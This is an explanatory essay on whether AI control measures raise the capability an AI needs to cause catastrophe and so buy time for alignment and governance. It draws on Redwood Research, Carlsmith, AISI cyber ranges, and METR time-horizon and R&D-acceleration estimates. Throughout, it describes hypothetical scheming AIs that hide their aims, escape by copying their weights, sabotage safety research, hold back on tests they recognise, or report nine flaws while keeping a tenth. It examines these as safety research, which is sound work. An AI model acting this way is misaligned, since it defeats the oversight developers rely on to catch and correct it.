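# Whether AI control raises the capability threshold for catastrophe and buys time for alignment and governance

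## What is the claim that control raises the threshold for catastrophe?

AI control is a class of safety measures that would prevent a catastrophe even if an artificial intelligence (AI) system were trying to cause one. It differs from alignment, which means making an AI reliably pursue what its developers intend, so that it does not try to cause harm. One argument for control is that it gives people more time to work on alignment, with AI systems doing much of the research, and on laws and agreements to govern the technology. Every improvement in the defences around an AI, such as a better secured server, raises the level of intelligence the AI would need to get past them and cause a catastrophe, and developers take longer to reach that higher level.

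### Alignment, control and scheming

An AI is misaligned when it pursues something other than what its developers intended. Developers train a modern AI on examples and feedback instead of programming its aims directly, and they have no dependable way to inspect what it ends up pursuing. Some misalignment is tolerable, as when a coding assistant learns to pass the tests without solving the problem. Control researchers worry mainly about scheming, in which a misaligned AI hides its aims and acts strategically to gain power later.

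Alignment and control resemble two ways a bank can guard against theft by its tellers. Alignment is like checking references and interviewing carefully, in the hope of hiring only people who do not want to steal. Control is like fitting the vault with two locks, giving the keys to different people and counting the cash every night, so that a teller who does want to steal cannot. A scheming AI is like a teller who took the job in order to rob the vault and works impeccably for years until someone hands over both keys. Years of good conduct do not distinguish that teller from an honest one. The locks work the same way on both, but a more skilled thief requires better locks.

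The argument uses a definition of control from *The case for ensuring that powerful AIs are controlled*, published by the nonprofit Redwood Research in January 2024. Redwood argues that AI companies should make sure their safety measures prevent unacceptable outcomes even if their AIs are misaligned and deliberately try to subvert those measures. It says a set of measures has the control property when a model that may be scheming cannot find and carry out any plan with more than a small probability of an unacceptable outcome. The model might, for instance, copy its own weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) off the company's servers, or hack the data centre in which it runs. Redwood compares this approach to that of companies that take security seriously, which assume that some of their employees are working for an adversary because making sure that none are is too hard.

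Under this definition, control depends on both the defences and the particular model. The same measures can control one model and fail against its more capable successor, so it makes sense to speak of a threshold. Redwood also counts it as a success if the company catches the AI in the act before any catastrophe, because Redwood thinks clear evidence of a plot would make people much more willing to stop and find a real solution.

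Control does not replace alignment in this scheme. For a scheming AI to cause a catastrophe, both have to fail:

P(catastrophe from scheming) = P(scheming) × P(catastrophe, given scheming)

Alignment work lowers the first factor and control lowers the second. In Redwood's own example, if the chance that an AI schemes is 10% and control brings the chance of catastrophe from a schemer down to 10%, the overall risk from scheming is 1%. (Redwood mostly uses "alignment" in a narrower sense, to mean only that a model is not scheming. An AI can avoid scheming and still fail to do what its developers intend.)

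Even though the first factor could in principle go to zero, the second is worth working on, mostly because it looks easier to measure. In *AI Control with Buck Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt* (Filan, 2024), a podcast interview with two Redwood researchers, Shlegeris gave two reasons why people might be safe from an AI: it might not try to cause problems, or it might try as hard as it can and be unable to. He thought the inability was far simpler to reason about. Greenblatt added that with alignment it is often unclear whether an intervention helps or hurts. Training an AI on better feedback could make it less likely to act against its developers, or more likely. If the developers then observe good behaviour, a schemer would have behaved the same way.

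That advantage is real but smaller than it first appears. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) found that models now more commonly distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. This complicates tests of control as well as alignment, because testing control requires finding out what a model can do, and a model that recognises the test might hold back. Redwood anticipated this kind of problem, writing that if an evaluation put the chance of catastrophe from a scheming AI at under 1%, the true figure would more likely be 5% to 20%, because the evaluation itself may be faulty.

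### Which AI systems control could work for

An older idea in AI safety, usually called boxing, was to confine an AI so tightly that it could hardly affect anything. Greenblatt told Filan that control could in a sense be called boxing too, but that the word suggests only restriction, whereas control also includes watching how an AI behaves in many different situations. People who talked about boxing also tended to imagine an immensely powerful system with almost no freedom to act. Redwood has in mind systems that are roughly as capable as humans and have fairly broad permissions, because the aim is to get a lot of work out of them.

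Redwood defines "transformatively useful" AI as AI that could substantially reduce the risk from later AIs if people used it fully. It would probably do this by greatly speeding up research and development, perhaps thirtyfold. Redwood borrows a list of suitable tasks from Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk. The list includes alignment research, finding and patching security holes, detecting dangerous AI systems elsewhere, and helping to enforce agreements not to build certain systems. The definition doesn't depend on commercial value, so an AI could be very profitable without meeting it.

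An AI that can do all this needs broad knowledge and the ability to plan, write software and understand its own situation. Redwood thinks those abilities would also make it very dangerous, meaning able to cause an existential catastrophe if nobody took countermeasures. It calls an AI "uncontrollable" only if the AI is so good at evading the countermeasures, or at sabotaging tests of them, that controlling it is no longer feasible. Redwood's central bet is that, as developers build more capable models, they will reach systems that are both very useful and very dangerous before they reach uncontrollable ones. The least capable models are too weak to scheme, and in early 2024 Redwood placed GPT-4, OpenAI's model at the time, among them.

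Redwood admits that it finds this bet hard to justify briefly, since its optimism came from working through many cases. Each technique it had thought of had some conditions under which an AI could defeat it, but its researchers were optimistic because it seemed hard for an AI to get around all of a careful company's measures at once.

They write that control "won't work for arbitrarily powerful AIs" because it depends on checks by humans and by weaker AIs that humans have reason to trust. If the most capable AI is too far ahead of those checkers, they can no longer tell whether its work is safe, and testers can no longer estimate what it could do if it tried. This could happen with an AI that is vastly better than any human at hacking or persuasion, even if its other abilities are unremarkable. For superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field,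 Redwood expects safety to be impossible without alignment or some other method that doesn't depend on the AI being unable to cause harm. It advises companies to hold off building such systems for as long as weaker ones can do the critical work.

### Shear's objection and the g(doom) reply

Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch who was interim chief executive of OpenAI in November 2023, objected to control because of this limit. He thought control was a bad way to solve the problem because it pits people against an opponent that keeps getting stronger. "If the process continues you just lose eventually," he wrote on Twitter.

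The argument about thresholds comes from a comment on the Redwood article, which the commenter had first posted on Twitter as a reply to Shear. The commenter liked control because it complements alignment and because people can develop it incrementally, first controlling an AI of about human ability and then a slightly superhuman one. The defences can improve along with the AI, because the AI can help with them. A more capable system can find more of the vulnerabilities in a company's code, and at some point a system might write provably secure code, meaning that a mathematical proof rules out specified kinds of flaw. The commenter conceded that this would not be a perfect guarantee, but thought it would help a great deal if it came before AI got really dangerous.

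People in the field often measure progress by P(doom), the overall probability of an AI catastrophe. The commenter objected that P(doom) is "nonlocal", meaning that the effect of one person's work on it depends on how everyone else responds and on how that work affects the release of the next generation of AIs. Suppose an engineer hardens a company's servers. P(doom) falls if an AI would otherwise have escaped through them, but it might rise if the company, feeling safer, deploys a more dangerous model a year earlier. The engineer has no good way to tell which effect is larger, and so cannot use P(doom) to choose between tasks.

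Such estimates can change too much within one conversation to be much help to someone deciding what to work on. In a separate discussion, a correspondent claimed that their P(doom) would halve if AI companies routinely published detailed safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe to use. Richard Ngo, in *All of Richard_Ngo's Comments + Replies*, objected that no single change like this should be able to halve it, since so many other factors matter as much or more, including some that nobody has thought of. The correspondent conceded that the true effect might be a couple of percentage points, but later reported that when they imagined how the future might go, the change still removed about half of the cases in which humans lose control.

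The commenter proposed replacing P(doom) with g(doom), the level of general intelligence (g) at which bad things happen, and said each person should try to raise it. For example, making servers 10% more secure might mean that an AI has to be 1% more intelligent to escape, and making alignment techniques 10% better might mean that an AI becomes misaligned 1% later in its training. The commenter made up these numbers to illustrate the idea, so they are not estimates of the real effect.

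The difference between the two illustrations matters for the case for control. Strictly, a catastrophe threshold is the level of general intelligence at which an AI could cause a catastrophe, given the defences in place. Only better servers affect that threshold directly, because they change what an AI of a given intelligence can do, while better alignment techniques change when it develops goals its developers did not intend.

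The claimed advantage of g(doom) is that people can work on it without forecasting the whole future. For example, an engineer can test whether a server has become harder to break into. This is mostly right, but the threshold also depends on what others do. If one company hardens its servers while another leaves an equally capable AI poorly guarded, the capability level at which a catastrophe becomes possible somewhere in the world hardly changes. That level rises only when enough people strengthen the other weak points too.

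The commenter expected readers to ask what happens when AI developers reach the higher threshold, as they will if they keep going. The commenter answered that individuals should make contributions that add up, across thousands of people, to a lower P(doom), rather than each try to solve the whole problem. Control contributes by raising g(doom), which buys time for "automated alignment, governance efforts, etc." Automated alignment research is alignment research that AI systems do wholly or largely themselves. The commenter thus concedes Shear's point that control would lose an endless contest, and relies on other people's work to end the contest first. Another reader of the article objected that this incremental picture assumes that capability will not leap suddenly and that lessons from weaker systems will carry over to stronger ones.

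### The steps of the argument

Written out, the argument makes three claims, and a person can accept one of them while rejecting the next.

Better defences raise the capability threshold at which an AI can cause a catastrophe, so some AIs that could have caused one no longer can. The improvement doesn't help if the routes to catastrophe bypass the defences, or if an AI arrives so far above the old threshold that no practical improvement would have stopped it.

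If the ability of the most capable AI grows at a steady rate r, raising the threshold by Δg delays AI from reaching it by Δg / r. The same improvement in security therefore buys less time when progress is fast. If better defences let a company hand more of its AI research to AI systems, they may also increase r, which would offset some of the delay. The formula assumes that developers do not stop. With capability restraint, meaning that they slow down or halt when safety requires it, the same rise in the threshold could buy much more time.

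People use the time that control buys to make later systems safe. Before AI reaches the raised threshold, either alignment research must produce AIs that could cause a catastrophe but wouldn't, or governance must keep anyone from building AIs that would. Extra months are decisive if the work would otherwise have finished slightly late, but achieve little if it is decades behind or nobody is doing it. If the alignment work succeeds in time, later systems can be safe even if they are what Redwood calls uncontrollable, meaning far too capable for any control measure to hold.

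## How can better defences raise the capability needed for catastrophe?

Whether an AI can cause a catastrophe depends on its capability and on the defences around it. The same model might be harmless on a guarded server with no internet connection but dangerous if it had a company's passwords. Let d stand for all the defences around an AI and T(d) for the resulting catastrophe threshold. An AI's permissions count as part of d, because an AI that is allowed to change a company's code has less to overcome than one that is only allowed to suggest changes.

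### The capability frontier and the safety range

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, gives a simple model of this in the third essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* A developer's "capability frontier" is the most powerful AI it has built or deployed. Its "safety range" extends up to the most powerful AI it could build or deploy safely. The developer's task is to keep its capability frontier within its safety range.

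Safety progress widens the range of capabilities a developer can handle safely, and capability restraint holds the frontier back while that range is too narrow. The developer also has to evaluate risks well enough to know where the range ends. Carlsmith compares this to exploring a dark cave that has patches of toxic slime. Safety progress is a lamp that melts the slime, risk evaluation is a weak torch for finding it, and capability restraint is the willingness to stand still until the way is clear. Better defences are little use if the developer can't detect the risks or won't stop for them.

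Carlsmith counts both shaping an AI's motivations and restricting its options as safety progress, so the safety range is a broader idea than the catastrophe threshold. Control widens the range by raising the threshold, and alignment can extend the range past the threshold. If a company doesn't know how to align its AIs, its safety range ends at the threshold.

Carlsmith puts capability on a single line only for simplicity. He calls real capability "extremely multi-dimensional" and says developers should think of avoiding unsafe regions of it. This is a problem for g(doom) too, because a single number works only as far as an AI's skills improve together. Two AIs might be equally intelligent on average, but if one is best at hacking and the other at persuading people, more secure servers would protect much more against the first. The end of the safety range also depends on how much risk people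 will accept, so a developer that tolerates a 10% chance of disaster has a wider range than one that tolerates 1%.

### What the 10% and 1% figures would imply

The commenter's invented figures, in which 10% more security raises the intelligence needed to escape by 1%, imply an elasticity, which is roughly the percentage change in one quantity for each 1% change in another:

elasticity = ln(1.01) / ln(1.10) ≈ 0.104

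If the elasticity stays constant, making servers k times as secure multiplies the intelligence needed to escape by k^0.104. Doubling security raises the threshold by about 7.5%, and a tenfold gain raises it by about 27%. To double the threshold, a company would have to make its servers roughly 760 times as secure.

A constant elasticity is only one way to extend the example. If every further 10% of the original security added 1% of the original threshold, then doubling security would raise the threshold by 10%, and a tenfold increase would raise it by 90%. Both curves fit the commenter's example, and nobody has measured a second point to distinguish them. The true relationship might not be smooth. If a server has two equally easy ways in, closing one may achieve almost nothing until the other is closed too.

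Neither quantity has an agreed unit. One possible measure of security is the effort an expert needs to break a defence. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has used this measure for jailbreaking, which means getting a model to answer requests it is supposed to refuse. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) describes two models released six months apart, one of which took 40 times as much expert effort to jailbreak as the other. So defences can improve a lot in a short time, but this figure covers only one defence against human misuse and doesn't measure how hard it would be for an AI to escape from a server.

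"One per cent more intelligent" is even harder to define. IQ scores rank people against one another and have no true zero, so percentages of IQ mean little. Researchers can measure the length of the tasks an AI completes, but that length has been doubling within months, so a 1% rise would be tiny.

### Evidence from simulated networks

AISI has come closer to measuring the effect with cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that an AI tries to attack. The first, "The Last Ones", represents a small, weakly defended company network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the 32-step attack. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the AI company Anthropic, was the first to finish it. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) reports that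 a newer version did better a month later. The newer version was also the first model to finish a second range, "Cooling Tower", which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

AISI then built a much better defended network, Zero Energy, with help from a security company. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK government's authority on cyber security, helped review the design. Unlike The Last Ones, Zero Energy had no way through that its builders had deliberately left. AISI published the results in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* on 1 December 2026, less than eight months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

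| Network | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones (weakly defended) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 of 32 steps on average |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | finished in 3 of 10 attempts; 22 steps on average |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, May 2026 | finished in 6 of 10 attempts |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | finished in 3 of 10 attempts |
| Zero Energy (hardened) | GPT-5.6 Sol | failed every attempt |
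| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | succeeded in every completed run |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | succeeded in all 12 attempts |

GPT-5.6 Sol is the most informative model here because it attacked both networks. The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* (2026) reported that it nearly completed the attack on the weakly defended network, whereas it never broke the hardened one. The two networks differ in more than their defences, so this isn't a clean experiment, but it is good evidence that better defences raise the capability an attacker needs.

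Zero Energy is also evidence that people can overestimate how much defences raise the capability an attacker needs. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it, and a model solved it the first time AISI used it, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would succeed, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026). If specialists in measuring AI capability can be this wrong about a network they built themselves, an AI company should allow a wide margin for error when it relies on an estimate of its own threshold.

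In some respects, the test was easier than a real attack would be. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no human or AI team responded to the intrusion, and a misconfiguration gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* (2026), the NCSC's Peter Haigh cautioned that the results don't prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation and are no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. The lack of a security team matters a great deal for control, which relies on watching the AI and stopping it as well as on keeping it out.

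On the other hand, Haigh thought Zero Energy might be more secure than many real networks, and AISI called the results "a floor, not a ceiling". The newer model was also cheaper to use, with a median run costing $168 against $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Help Net Security. Lower prices let an attacker afford more attempts, and it doesn't need every attempt to succeed.

### The easiest route sets the threshold

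Breaking into a network is only one way an AI could start a catastrophe. It might escape from the company's servers. It might stay where it is and sabotage the company's safety research, so that the next model comes out misaligned without anyone noticing. Or the catastrophe might come from another developer's AI. Each route has its own threshold, and the overall threshold is the lowest of them:

T = min(T_escape, T_sabotage, T_other)

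Suppose that, on some scale of general intelligence, a company's AI could escape at 100 and successfully sabotage research at 108, while another developer's AI could cause a catastrophe at 112. The overall threshold is the lowest of these, 100. If the company doubles the security of its servers, the commenter's figures imply that the escape threshold rises to about 107.5, and the overall threshold rises with it. If the company makes its servers ten times as secure, the escape threshold rises to about 127, but the overall threshold rises only to 108, because sabotage now has the lowest threshold. About 70% of the gain in the escape threshold therefore does not raise the overall threshold.

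The company could respond by checking its research more carefully, which might raise the sabotage threshold to 120. The overall threshold would then be 112, and protecting its own AI couldn't raise it further. If the other developer's threshold had been 95 all along, none of the company's work would have changed the overall threshold.

A low threshold does no harm until an AI reaches it, so that last case is less bad than it looks. If the careful company's best AI is at 105 and the other developer's is at 80, the careful company's AI is the more urgent danger unless its escape and sabotage thresholds are both above 105. Raising them above that level prevents a catastrophe now, even though the other developer will become the weak point once its AI gains another 15 points.

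Nobody knows these numbers, so a company can't tell which route to catastrophe is easiest. It therefore makes sense to strengthen defences against several routes at once, and to favour measures that work against more than one. For instance, a monitor that reviews an AI's actions might catch either an escape attempt or tampering with research.

Within a single route, an AI has to complete every unavoidable step, so the hardest one sets the route's threshold. To survive elsewhere, an escaped AI would need to obtain money and computers, copy itself onto those computers and keep its access to them. AISI tests simplified versions of such tasks. On 11 of them, the best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded over 60% of the time. They did best at obtaining money and computing power, and struggled to copy themselves and keep access. AISI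 judged that they were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, and it had seen no evidence of models spontaneously trying to replicate.

An AI that averages 60% can therefore look closer to surviving on its own than it is, if its failures are concentrated in steps it can't skip. AISI mainly treats failure on its tests as evidence that a model probably can't replicate itself, since a model that passed them all still might not manage the whole sequence. Any step of a real attempt could also fail, so even moderately difficult obstacles help. An AI with an independent 80% chance of getting past each of five obstacles would get past all five only about a third of the time.

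### Weakly protected developers and open-weight models

A careful company can do little on its own about another developer's AI. Carlsmith points out that competing developers may each take greater risks because they fear the other will gain power or market share. But he adds that developers can improve one another's safety, for example by sharing research and good practice. A company that publishes its control methods could raise the overall threshold more than one that spends the same effort making its own servers a little harder to break into.

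Sharing methods helps much less with open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, modify and run. The developer of a closed model can monitor how people use it, ban dangerous users and withdraw the model if necessary. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) explains that these options are lost for good once the weights are public. Users can also often easily undo the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. Some places may still run an open-weight model under good defences, but nobody can ensure that all of them do. The threshold then depends on the place with the weakest defences and on how well the rest of the world can defend itself.

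In the discussion of Redwood Research's article on control, a commenter argued that the capability threshold for catastrophic danger is much lower for open-weight models. A respondent largely agreed, and guessed that there would be about an 80% chance of humans losing control or of more than a billion deaths if an AI were open, scheming and transformatively powerful, and alignment techniques were about as good as they were in early 2024. The 80% assumes that the AI is scheming, so if such an AI had a 10% chance of scheming, the scheming case would contribute 8 percentage points of risk. The respondent lowered the figure to about 20% if there were an alignment method that anyone could easily use and that worked at any level of capability. Some danger would remain because people could still use such an AI to do harm. The respondent also noted that government action would change these figures.

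AISI found that the leading open-weight models performed about as well at cyber tasks as the best closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been 6 to 10 months. The gap depended on the task, as Carlsmith's caveat about capability would suggest. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, trailed by about four months on short, separate tasks but by nearly seven on The Last Ones. AISI warned that open models might take longer to match the latest closed ones, because those had made unusually large gains.

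One open-weight model soon got through the same network. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI released in July, finished The Last Ones in 1 of 10 attempts, about three months after the first closed model did. It was much less reliable than the leaders, reaching step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. Its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attacks.

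When one company's defences raise the threshold for its own model, a similarly capable model without them may become available within months. The company's work protects people mainly while only a few developers have AI that capable.

### Whether AI helps defenders first

The commenter hoped that AI would keep raising the threshold by finding the flaws in a company's code and eventually writing code that is provably secure. There is some evidence that AI can help find flaws. AISI spent two weeks using several advanced models to look for weaknesses in a test version of its own research platform. It found and fixed several real problems, including a previously unknown error in its cloud settings that would have let attackers impersonate other users. This was a single exercise by specialists working on their own system, so it doesn't show how well an ordinary organisation would do.

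Provably secure code is a much more ambitious goal. A proof can show that a program meets a specification, but the specification may leave something out, and attackers don't have to go through the program. The error that AISI found was in the settings of its cloud environment, and Zero Energy had one in its router settings despite five months of work and an outside review. A proof about a program's code wouldn't catch either error unless someone had also specified how the surrounding system should be set up. It also wouldn't stop an AI from persuading an employee to let it out. Verified code could close off some routes entirely, but the threshold would then depend on the remaining routes.

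Proofs are especially useful for control because a company can check them with a small, simple program, without trusting whoever wrote them. It could therefore accept verified code even from an AI that it suspects of scheming, provided that people understand the specification. Ordinary searches for flaws don't offer this protection, because a scheming AI could report nine flaws and keep a tenth for itself, and the company would see no sign that anything was missing.

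Defenders often get a head start on outside attackers, because a developer can give them access to a closed model before models without safeguards catch up. AISI describes an "adaptation buffer", the time between when defenders learn of or anticipate a capability and when malicious people can use it. But defenders have to use that time. The NCSC now urges organisations to deal with vulnerabilities "within hours, not days", according to Infosecurity Magazine. The Jakarta Post reported recent AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a UK government department. Safeguards also don't improve automatically as models become more capable. AISI found that capability explained only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attacks, and that developers' effort on defences mattered much more.

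A company doesn't get this head start against its own AI, because its most capable model is both its best tool for finding flaws and the possible attacker. The company can use older models that it has more reason to trust, but they may miss flaws the newest one would find. It can also use the newest model and check its work, or ask another company's model to look for flaws the newest model left out.

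However, the company chooses when to give the new model more freedom. It could first have the model search for flaws under tight restrictions, then fix the flaws it finds before giving it broader access. If the model gets broad access on the first day, it could exploit any flaws that only it can find.

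## How much time does a higher threshold buy?

The time bought is Δg / r, the rise in the threshold divided by the speed at which the most capable AI improves. In the earlier illustration, a company made its servers ten times as secure and the overall threshold rose from 100 to 108. If the company's best AI gains 2 points a month, it reaches 108 four months after it reaches 100. The company gets the full four months only if it finishes the work before its AI reaches the old threshold. If the AI is at 105 when the work is finished, a catastrophe was already possible before the improvement, and the company gets about six weeks of safety.

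In practice, capability rises in jumps, because companies finish models one at a time. Suppose a new model arrives every four months and is 8 points better than the last. If the threshold rises by 2 points, there is a one-in-four chance that the model that would have crossed the old threshold falls short of the new one, which delays the crossing by four months, until the next model. Otherwise there is no delay. The average delay is still one month, as the formula predicts.

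### Converting longer tasks into months

Nobody can measure general intelligence in points like these. The nearest practical substitute is the time horizon, which is how long a task can take a skilled person and still be completed by an AI at a stated success rate. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, works out how long each of 228 tasks would take a skilled person and finds the length at which an AI succeeds half the time. In January 2026 it put the horizon at 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, both released by Anthropic in 2025.

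Time horizons have grown roughly exponentially, so it is natural to count in doublings. If better defences make the task an AI must complete to cause a catastrophe k times as long, then:

time bought = log₂(k) × doubling time

Suppose that breaking out of a company's servers would take a human expert 20 hours, and that better defences raise this to 80 hours. The task is then four times as long, so AI time horizons must double twice more to reach it. METR estimates that horizons have doubled every 89 days since 2024, so the delay would be about 6 months. Over METR's full series since 2019, the doubling time is about 196 days, which would make the delay 13 months. Later estimates fall between the two. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives a doubling time of roughly four months, which would make the delay 8 months.

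AISI separately tracks cyber tasks, which are closer to what an AI would have to do to escape from a server. In February 2026 it estimated that the length of cyber tasks AI can complete was doubling every 4.7 months. A defence that made the escape task ten times as long would add 3.3 doublings, or about 16 months at that rate. Newer models have exceeded that trend, so 16 months is probably an overestimate.

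| Doubling time | Time bought if the task is 4 times as long | Time bought if the task is 10 times as long |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days (METR, since 2024) | 6 months | 10 months |
| About 4 months (Anthropic) | 8 months | 13 months |
| 4.7 months (AISI, cyber tasks, February 2026) | 9 months | 16 months |
| 196 days (METR, since 2019) | 13 months | 21 months |

Long delays are very hard to achieve because the delay grows only with the logarithm of the task length at the threshold. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every four months, a two-year delay would require a threshold task 64 times as long, and a ten-year delay would require one about a billion times as long. Better defences could plausibly give people months or a few years, but decades would require capability restraint.

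AISI's two simulated networks offer a rough check on these numbers. Less than eight months after a model first finished the weakly defended network, AISI reported that models could solve the hardened one. The comparison is imperfect, but the gap is in the same range as the numbers in the table.

### Why these figures are not forecasts

The arithmetic starts from factors of 4 and 10, which are its weakest part. They are assumptions, because nobody has measured how much a given defence lengthens the task of causing a catastrophe.

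The tasks behind the doubling times are also a narrow sample. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, they mostly involve software engineering, machine learning and cyber security, and they are self-contained, with success criteria a program can check. METR calls them much "cleaner" than real paid work and has found that AI does worse on messier tasks. Escaping would be a messy task, because the AI would have to hide its actions from people who might respond.

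A shorter horizon on messy tasks affects the date of a catastrophe more than the time a higher threshold buys. Suppose AI's horizon on messy tasks is a tenth of its horizon on clean ones but doubles just as fast. AI would reach both the old threshold and the new one later, but the time between them would stay the same. That time changes only if AI improves at a different rate on messy tasks, which is much harder to measure.

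The same reasoning applies to the choice of success rate. METR's horizons at 50% and 80% success have grown at very similar rates, so a fourfold increase in difficulty buys about the same time at either level. But a scheming AI that expected to be caught if it failed might act only if its odds were better than 80%. METR doesn't report a horizon at 99%, because measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

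Measurements are also poor at the task lengths that matter most. METR considers readings above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and the escape in the illustration starts at 20 hours. Of the 31 tasks that METR expects to take a person at least eight hours, it has timed people on only five and estimated the rest. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* adds that reviewers judged at least 16% of the apparent successes they looked at on tasks longer than eight hours illegitimate, so AI may have been getting credit for cheating. Many of the newest models have no reading.

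Even the choice of test tasks noticeably affects the estimate of time bought. When METR revised its task set in January 2026, its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, although the models were mostly the same. With that revision alone, a fourfold improvement buys about 6 months instead of 7. METR corrected an error in its method in March, and Metavert gives the corrected doubling time since 2023 as 129 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 104 to 158. Across that interval, a fourfold improvement would buy between 7 and 10 months, even if everything else in the calculation were right.

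### What happens if AI speeds up AI research

If AI progresses twice as fast, the same rise in the threshold buys half as much time. The time gained depends on how fast AI moves from the old threshold to the new one, a period that may be years away. If progress speeds up before then, a company that plans with today's doubling time will overestimate how much time its defences buy.

Growth in horizons in particular may speed up. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, reports that many people expect it to be faster than exponential, because an AI that has learned to plan and correct its errors well enough for tasks lasting weeks should be able to manage tasks lasting months too. Suppose, for illustration, that the next doubling takes 4 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. A fourfold improvement would buy 7.6 months if AI were at the old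 threshold today, but 4.5 months if AI reached that threshold only after five more doublings.

On that assumption, all future doublings would take only 40 months in total, so no defence could buy more time than that unless the acceleration slowed. It would eventually slow because companies would run short of chips, electricity or data, but this might not happen before AI reached the threshold.

Faster progress also leaves less time for testing. A company has to check its defences again for each new model. Rodriguez points out in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that when each model helps build the next one sooner, people have less time to verify that a model is safe before it starts helping. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI systems.) If a proper check takes a month, it fills a quarter of a four-month cycle but half of a two-month one, and a company in a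 race will be tempted to shorten the check.

Halving the time doesn't necessarily halve what people can do with it. If AI also doubles the speed of alignment research, three months could yield as much research as six would have. AI would probably speed up governance much less, because legislators and treaty negotiators would still need time to agree.

### Evidence that AI progress is speeding up

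AI progress has already sped up at least once for reasons that need not involve AI doing research. Epoch AI, a research organisation, found strong evidence of acceleration since 2023 in three of the four measures it examined. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, appear to be the cause. They made a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. Epoch could not determine the exact growth rate because several curves fit the data well.

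Whether AI is now accelerating its own development is a harder question. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". The company meets it when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is plausibly the cause.

In August 2026, Anthropic publicly acknowledged a considerable speed-up from AI but put it at less than twofold. In September it had still found no sustained twofold speed-up. In the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which describes the model's tests, Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

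Anthropic was less certain in an unpublished version of the August report, which Brinsa describes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). There, Anthropic put the central estimate just below two and added that it was plausible the true figure was higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed its early-warning threshold.

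The most detailed evidence so far comes from METR's own investigation, in which staff spent eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. They concluded in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true speedup were near 1.3 times or 3 times.

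The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that this was not caused by faster growth in the computing power used to train models. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other factors probably played a large part in late 2025.

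The estimate depends heavily on how METR did the analysis. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that it ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable analytical choices, and fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. That figure may be lower because the index underrated Anthropic's earlier models, which would make the company's recent progress look faster than it was. METR also warned that the index favours tasks that are easy to check, and that Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, but it noted signs that some growth rates had recently risen again.

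Outsiders can't settle this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. In his reply, which appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research. So Anthropic largely accepts a finding that is awkward for it, which is some reason to take the finding seriously.

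METR's comparison period covers nearly the same months as its 89-day trend in time horizons. If Anthropic's horizons were now doubling twice as fast, about every 44 days, raising the threshold for catastrophe to tasks four times as long would delay it by 3 months instead of 6. With METR's wider range of 1.3 to 3 times as fast, the delay would be between 2 and 4.5 months. Published time horizons don't show growth this fast, and the four-month figure is slower than the 89-day trend. But Anthropic published that figure before it finished training the newest internal models that METR examined, and a benchmark index need not rise in step with time horizons.

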